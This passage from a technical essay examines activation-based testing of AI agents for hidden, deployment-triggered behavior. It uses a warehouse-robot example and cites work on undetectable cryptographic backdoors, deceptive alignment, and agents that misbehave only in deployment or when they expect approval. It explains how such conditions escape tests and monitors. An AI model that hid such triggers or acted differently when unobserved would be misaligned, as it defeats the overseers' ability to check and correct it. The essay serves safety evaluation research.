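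The same choice arises in perturbation tests. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes latent adversarial training as sampling from a particular model of the activations, roughly the recorded activations plus Gaussian noise. On this view, limiting the size of a perturbation excludes noise less likely than some threshold.

Measuring how often such noise causes a failure, instead of looking for the worst case, does not settle how large a change to allow. The robot with the hidden threshold fails if one activation rises by 0.1, and the harmless robot fails if 100 activations rise by a total of 1. If every activation receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the total noise across the 100 activations has a standard deviation of 0.5. Both robots then fail equally often, about 2.3% of the time, because each fails when the relevant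 noise exceeds two standard deviations.

### A probability over which inputs?

All these estimates apply to a stated distribution of inputs, which somebody has to choose. Wu and Hilton suggest one "wide enough" to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability. The definition of a catastrophe would then have to be so strict that a harmless model's behavior could not meet it by accident. ARC's simplest idea for widening the distribution is to add noise to the training inputs.

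This might work on the warehouse robot. Random noise added to simulated images will very rarely look like real camera noise and push d above 0.9. Sampling would probably never produce such an image, but an estimator that follows d through the network could still assign it a nonzero probability.

It works much less well for RSA-2048. Each prime factor has 309 digits, so a string of random digits would match a given factor with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁹. *Low Probability Estimation* points out that even a correct estimate of the risk would then be so small that training to reduce it would have practically no effect on the model. ARC hopes eventually to include in the estimate what the model itself knows about the inputs it will meet, but has not worked out how.

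A more general objection is that even a perfect estimator can miss failures in deployment, because whoever chooses the input distribution beforehand may not know how deployment differs. If the distribution consists of the simulator's images, the true probability that the warehouse robot leaves its route is zero. A perfect estimator would return zero, which is correct for the simulator but useless for predicting what happens in deployment. The crude bell curve's estimate of 7 in a million was better only because it got the simulator's probability wrong.

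Importance sampling can also be combined with changes to a model's activations. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026), who steer a copy of a language model so that it gives harmful answers to a given prompt more often. They then correct for how much likelier the steered copy was than the original to give each answer, in order to estimate how often the original model would give harmful answers. A harmful answer that the original would practically never give to that prompt adds almost nothing to the estimate. A tester could do the same with a robot policy that chooses its actions partly at random, but the estimate would cover only the images in the test. On a simulated image, the warehouse robot's estimated chance of leaving its route would still be zero.

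### Contrasting texts and contrasting observations

The steering experiments avoided this problem because a text can describe a situation that isn't present. A tester can write one passage about an evaluation and another about real use, run a language model on both, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The model's training data included text about tests and deployment, so the passages may activate the same representations as the real situations would. But they may activate only the model's representation of the topic, and a vector built from that could change what the model writes about tests without changing how it behaves in one.

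For a motor policy, the corresponding vector is the difference between its activations on a real image and on a simulated one. Mini and colleagues could compute a vector for the cheese in their maze because they had images with and without it. The warehouse robot's testers have only simulated images. If they had recordings of the real situation, they could run the policy on those instead.

Robots that take written instructions fall between the two. A tester could show such a robot the same simulated aisle twice, once with an instruction that calls it a simulation and once with one that calls it a working warehouse, and use the difference in activations as a steering vector. This could reveal behavior that depends on a concept the policy learned from language, but not behavior that changes when camera noise crosses a threshold, because both images would contain the same noise.

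## False alarms and missed behavior

The warehouse robot failed the activation test when the testers raised its hidden unit h to 0.15. The alarm was correct because h also reaches 0.15 on the real floor. If the operator then fits better cameras that keep the noise measure d at or below 0.85, h never exceeds 0.05, the output never exceeds 10 × 0.05 − 1 = −0.5, and the robot always keeps to its route. But the testers have no images from the floor, so they still set h to 0.15 and see the robot drive off, which is now a false alarm.

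The network's constants are the same in both cases but the cameras differ, so testers can't tell which case they are in by examining only the network. They need to know whether h = 0.15 is reachable, meaning that some observation, or history of observations, possible in deployment would produce it.

### How a change makes activations unreachable

Unreachable activations can arise even when every number comes from a real run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose two activations, plotted as a point, always stay within a circle of radius r around a center. One input puts the first activation at its maximum and leaves the second at the center. Another input does the reverse. If a researcher copies the first activation from the first run into the second, both are at their maximum. The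 point then lies √(r² + r²), or about 1.41r, from the center, which is outside the circle, so no input produces that combination.

The same thing happens with every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, if the researcher tries enough pairs. Grant, Han and colleagues also tested three common ways of changing activations and found that all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution. A search for the worst δ is even less likely to stay within that distribution, because it doesn't take its numbers from real runs.

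Leaving the set of reachable activations does not always cause an error. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a tiny network that turns a number x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

When the model runs on x = 1 with the value of h₃ copied in from a run on x = 5, its activations become (1, 0, 5). No input produces these activations, because h₁ and h₃ are always equal in an ordinary run. The output is 5, the same as for a real input of 5, because h₁ doesn't affect the output.

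The researchers then copy only the part of the activations that lies along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 again. But this time the output changes because the copy sets h₂ to 2, and h₂ is otherwise zero on every input. Someone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the network stores x in its first two activations. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and h₂ a dormant direction.

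For a tester, that output of 5 is not a false alarm, because a real input of 5 gives the same output. False alarms can arise when the search can set activations to any value. Suppose x stays between 0 and 1 in deployment, and an agent does harm if the output exceeds 1.5, which no input in that range causes. A search starting from x = 1 can still exceed 1.5 by raising h₂ by slightly more than 0.25. Raising h₃ instead would take more than 0.5. A gradient search changes h₂ twice as much as h₃, because h₂ has twice the weight, and nothing in the search favors the activations that real inputs produce.

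### The same effect in a trained network

Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The model is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, and it should supply the name "Mary". The researchers inserted activations from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order and measured how much this weakened the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning that the preference is gone on average.

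They compared changes inside one layer with changes to the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. For each, they searched for the single direction that mattered most and removed the part of it that does not affect the next computation.

| What the researchers replaced | Preference lost | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0% |
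| One direction in the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer, but replacing just one direction in that layer removed almost half of the preference. So a smaller change is not always closer to reality. If testers replace only a well-chosen part of a layer's activations with values from the real floor, they may remove something that normally cancels that part's effect, and cause a failure that replacing the whole layer would not.

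Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They show that the check in the table, removing the ignored part, also rejects h₃ in the tiny network, although h₃ plainly carries the signal. With x = 1 and a copied value of 5, the rest of that direction moves the output only to 1.8 after the removal. They also regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that one part of the model can matter without reversing the answer on its own, because several parts contribute to the choice.

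That dispute is about how the network normally computes its answer, whereas a tester only needs to know whether some input could produce the altered activations. Wu and colleagues call the set of activations that inputs can produce the data-induced submanifold. In the tiny network, it is the line where h₁ = h₃ and h₂ = 0. Nobody can write this set down for a large policy, and even if they could, it would include activations from images that no camera in the warehouse will ever record.

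### Limits fitted to recorded activations

Testers can try to keep the search close to recorded activations by confining each activation to its range in the simulator, but this rule can cause both misses and false alarms in the same test. It hides the robot's behavior because it holds h at 0. It also allows false alarms because separate ranges form a box, whose corners usually lie outside the region that real activations occupy. In the circle example, which has two activations, a corner is 1.41 times as far from the center as the farthest real point. For 100 activations that stay within a ball, it is √100 = 10 times as far.

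A stricter rule allows only mixtures of recorded patterns. Grant, Han and colleagues illustrate it with a small network that assigns an input to class A if its score is positive. The two natural class A patterns, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), score 0.25 and 0.5, and the two natural class B patterns score 0. Adding the average difference between the classes to each class B pattern makes its score positive. In one case, the score becomes positive only because a unit that is inactive on all four natural patterns becomes active. The researchers call this a hidden pathway.

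They then move the altered pattern to the nearest mixture of the class A patterns, and its score falls to 0. They take this to confirm that the change worked only because the activations were unnatural. However, that mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is halfway between the two real class A patterns, and the network gives both of those a positive score. If class A were the deployed state, this rule would hide behavior that every real input in the example produces.

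Grant, Han and colleagues also tried training the intervention to keep altered activations close to natural ones. On an artificial task, this reduced a measure of the distance between them from 0.032 to 0.007 without loss of accuracy. They warn that a smaller distance does not guarantee that hidden pathways are gone. The method also needs natural activations with the desired property as targets, and the warehouse robot's testers have none from deployment.

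Fitted limits are more useful when some real recordings exist. Suppose a trial week in the warehouse gives values of d up to 0.88. Then h reaches 0.08, the output reaches −0.2, and the robot stays on its route throughout. If the testers allow h to go 50% beyond its highest recorded value, to 0.12, the output is +0.2 and the robot leaves its route. This failure is just outside the recorded data, and a dirtier lens or a dimmer lamp might well produce it, so the testers know which conditions to try next.

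### Random changes as a control

A chosen change to an agent's activations may alter its behavior only because any change of that size would disturb the agent. Testing random changes of the same size can rule this out, but it doesn't show whether any input could produce the altered activations.

Suppose the robot's layer has 100 activations and a random change has a total length of 0.15. The typical change to any one activation is then 0.15/√100 = 0.015, but h has to rise by more than 0.1 to make the robot leave. Random changes would almost never do this, while raising h by 0.15 always does. This comparison looks equally convincing with the old cameras and the better ones, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Running the same search on a trusted policy can't distinguish them either, because the robot's policy is the same in both.

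A control can also depend on the scene. In another example by Grant, Han and colleagues, the same change to the activations leaves the answer at class A when a number representing the context is below 0.75, but switches it to class C when that number is between 0.75 and 1. Without the change, the answer would not be class C anywhere in that range. So a tester who makes the same change in many aisles may see trouble in only a few, even if no real situation would cause trouble in any of them. Grant, Han and colleagues recommend trying each intervention in different contexts and reporting how far it moves the activations from natural ones.

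### Looking for an input after the alarm

Testers can also start from the altered activations that caused a failure and search for an observation that would produce them. If f(x₀) + δ is the altered pattern, they look for the x that minimizes

‖f(x) − (f(x₀) + δ)‖.

For the warehouse robot, searching on h makes no progress at first because h is flat at zero. But d responds to the pixels, so a search can add noise to a simulated image until d reaches 0.95. This proves that some image makes the robot leave its route, but a camera may never take such an image, because the search may have found a speckled pattern that no lens and sensor would produce.

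The testers now have the much easier task of finding out how high d goes on images from the camera that the robot will carry. They can put that camera on a desk, run its images through the network and read off d. A value of 0.95 supports the alarm, while values that stay below 0.85 under varied lighting are a good reason to dismiss it. This check is the best remedy for a false alarm in the example, but it works only because someone has worked out that d measures camera noise.

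Failing to find a triggering input is much weaker evidence about an alarm than finding one. If the altered activation represents "the factors of RSA-2048 are present", the search will fail because no one knows those factors, even though a triggering input exists. Dismissing every alarm for which no one can find an input would discard the cases that activation tests are meant to catch.

### Two conditions at once

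A test can also miss behavior that a small change to the activations would reveal. Suppose the robot has two hidden units, h₁ for real camera noise and h₂ for the vibration of a concrete floor. It leaves its route when

100 × h₁ × h₂ − 1

is positive. In the simulator both units are zero, so the output is −1. The gradient for h₁ is 100 × h₂, which is zero, and the gradient for h₂ is zero for the same reason. Raising either unit alone changes nothing, even if the testers raise it to a million. Raising both to 0.15 gives 100 × 0.0225 − 1 = 1.25, and the robot drives off.

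Ordinary policies contain products like this. The gates in an LSTM memory multiply one activation by another, so if a gate stays closed in every test, the tests won't show behavior that depends on it being open.

With two units, the search can start with both at 0.01 instead of zero. Each then has a gradient of 1, and the search raises them together. With ten units multiplied together, each starting at 0.01, each gradient is proportional to 0.01⁹, or 10⁻¹⁸. A search whose steps are proportional to the gradient would barely move, though one with fixed-size steps could still follow the gradient. With ten separate thresholds, like those considered earlier, the search would have no gradient to follow.

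Redundancy can have a similar effect. If three units detect deployment and the robot acts only when at least two of them signal it, changing one unit doesn't change the robot's behavior. Makelov and colleagues mention that other researchers found a related problem in language models, where normally inactive components take over when someone disables the part they back up. A tester may then conclude that the disabled part had no role.

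*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a designer can convert any network into one that gives the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for all its weights, whatever the training objective. The new network is of similar size, with one more layer. It corrects errors, so changing any single weight has no effect. A method that relies on gradients can therefore fail on a network that behaves normally. However, the result is about weights rather than activations, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network.

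### Triggers hidden by cryptography

The main results of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues concern backdoors, and two of them are easy to confuse because they cover different observers.

In one result, the saboteur adds a digital signature checker to a trained classifier. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. If the input contains a valid signature, the checker sets the output. This works with any training method, assuming that secure signatures exist. The theorem is that an observer who can query the classifier but not look inside it can't tell the sabotaged version from the original in any reasonable time.

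Without breaking the signature scheme, even an observer who has all the weights can't find an input on which the two classifiers differ. The researchers make no attempt to hide the checker, though, so that observer may well notice it. The signature backdoor is a good case for an activation test, because a tester who can change activations only has to set the checker's output to "valid". But the test may raise an alarm when no danger remains. If the saboteur has destroyed the only copy of the secret key, nobody can produce the triggering input.

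The other result covers an observer who has the complete network and its training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts only the output layer. The saboteur follows the prescribed training but chooses the hidden weights so that adding a secret pattern to any input reverses the output. If certain standard mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient method can distinguish this network from one whose hidden weights were drawn at random without tampering.

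An activation test is an efficient method that uses the network's weights, so by the theorem it cannot flag sabotaged networks noticeably more often than honest ones. It may still flag some networks, but its detection rate would be about the same as its false-alarm rate, so its results would not help distinguish sabotaged networks from honest ones.

Later work extends this result in several directions:

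- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers any training method, provided that an obfuscation step follows it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can see how. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes the kind of obfuscation this requires as still impractical.
- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover some deep networks and even observers with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Their backdoor makes the network give almost the same output for two different inputs. In a robot, that could mean overlooking something rather than starting a new behavior.

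Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions for observers with full access. Someone without the secret pattern can efficiently find input changes that work better than the saboteur's own, so the secret gives the saboteur no special power, even though the network is still indistinguishable from an honest one.

### Replies to the undetectability results

ARC studies backdoors as a model of an agent that behaves well only until it sees evidence of deployment. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographic backdoor. ARC is not fully reassured by this, because people already struggle to understand most trained networks, so a condition could be hidden in one without any cryptography. It suggests using records of the training process, which may contain information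 that is hidden in the finished network, such as a saboteur's secret key.

A second reply is to look for the trigger when it arrives instead of in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this as a game. An attacker chooses an ordinary function and is then given a random trigger. The attacker makes a second function that differs from the first on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which pair it received.

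A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost always if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class of functions can fit. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect function's behavior, combines their outputs by vote, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the suspect function's output. A defender with realistic limits on computing time can't match this result for every class of function, again under cryptographic assumptions. ARC also doubts that the voting method would work against a deceptive agent, because the agent would choose the trigger by reasoning rather than at random, and the newly trained models might have the same problem.

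A third reply is to remove the backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this by never giving the model the suspicious input. In the simplest case, a model should compute 3x, but a saboteur has corrupted its answer for x = 7. To get the correct answer without entering 7, the user picks a random number, say 2.6, and subtracts it from 7 to get 4.4. The user then asks the model for its answers to 2.6 and 4.4 and adds them to get 7.8 + 13.2 = 21. The method requires the correct answers to follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a nearly linear function or a polynomial. A robot's correct wheel commands are unlikely to fit such a pattern across all camera images.

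Averaging the model's answers over slightly altered inputs applies more widely, but it works only if the model answers correctly on most inputs near the trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues note that a saboteur can corrupt the model's answers on all of those nearby inputs. The warehouse robot has the same problem without a saboteur, because every image from the floor contains real camera noise that slight alterations would not remove.

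### Behavior that the agent has not yet worked out

An activation test looks for a condition already present in the network. Some agents may not have that condition yet, and may behave well only because they haven't thought enough or lack information. Hubinger discusses this case, called suboptimality alignment, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. An agent might have no intention to deceive now but form one after thinking longer about its strategy or learning more about its situation. He concludes that an overseer must check what the agent would do in every situation it might meet, as well as what it does now. He adds that other AI systems could seek out the situations that make it misbehave.

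Suppose a more capable warehouse robot plans its route by comparing possible moves up to 10 steps ahead, and the assigned route always scores best within that range. If it looked 30 steps ahead, it would find that cutting through the staff entrance saves time. The staff entrance appears nowhere in a 10-step plan, so the testers have no activation to raise that stands for "use the staff entrance". They might force such a plan into the network's memory, but then they would have supplied the bad idea themselves and still would not know whether the robot would ever have arrived at it.

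Testers can examine the effect of extra thinking time more directly. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied updates its memory three times before each move. A tester could let such a network make 30 updates on the same observation and see whether its choice changes. The test doesn't start from artificial activations, though the extra updates might take the memory into states that normal operation never reaches. The method doesn't help with missing information, because testers would have to know what the agent is going to learn. It also doesn't apply to a policy without memory, which does the same amount of computation on every image.

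Hubinger raises a similar problem for agents that keep learning while in use. A guarantee about the tested agent does not automatically cover strategies it learns later. He also considers an agent that predicts its overseer's judgment and misbehaves only when it expects approval. Raising the right activation might bring out this behavior too, but the judge would rate it as acceptable, so the test would count it as a pass.

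### When later observations contradict the change

An agent with a memory may correct the testers' change before it does anything noticeable. Suppose the warehouse robot keeps a running average m of the noise measure and updates it ten times a second:

new m = 0.8 × old m + 0.2 × d.

The robot leaves its route while m is above 0.9. On the real floor, with d at 0.95, m rises from 0.6 to above 0.9 in nine updates, and the robot stays off its route from then on.

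In the simulator, d is 0.6. The testers set m to 1.0 and let the robot run. After one simulated image m is 0.92, and after two it is 0.856. The robot has moved at most 10 centimeters away from its route over two steps, and it now steers back. A judge who allows one meter of deviation reports no failure.

A single larger change would avoid a miss, but it would not be a good solution because it requires a plainly unreachable activation. To keep m above 0.9 for 21 steps, enough to break the one-meter rule, the testers would have to set it to about 27, although m never exceeds 0.95 on the real floor.

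The testers can instead reset m to 0.95 at every step. This works if m is the robot's only evidence of deployment, but other policies may also use other evidence, such as images. Such a policy would remember a real floor while receiving images of a simulated one, which does not happen in deployment. If it treats the mismatch as a sensor fault and stops, the testers learn how it handles faults but not what it does on a real floor. Arghal and colleagues found a related problem in a text maze, where changing part of the model's record of the maze had no effect while the rest still described the original.

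The problem grows with the length of the behavior. If the harmful act takes an hour, the simulator has to supply 36,000 images consistent with the injected belief. It also has to respond correctly to whatever the robot does in that hour, including in places nobody expected it to visit.

### How much a clean result is worth

A test that finds no failure is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have found one. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their policy has a hidden behavior. Let s be the share of such policies that the test catches, and f the share of harmless policies on which it raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a hidden behavior is

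0.1 × (1 − s) / [0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.9 × (1 − f)].

The table gives this figure, and the corresponding one after an alarm, for a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Share of hidden behaviors the test catches | Chance of a hidden behavior after a clean result | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

The last row applies when a tester faces a backdoor that no efficient method can detect. Developers who have not measured s don't know which row applies to them. They can estimate s by planting triggers in similar agents, but an estimate from behaviors that depend on a single condition is weak evidence about a behavior that depends on ten, or one that emerges only after an hour.

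Repeating the test does not necessarily help. A thousand searches that start with h₁ and h₂ at zero will all stall in the same place, so they reveal no more than one search would. The original warehouse robot will also pass every repeated search if the limits are fitted to the simulator.
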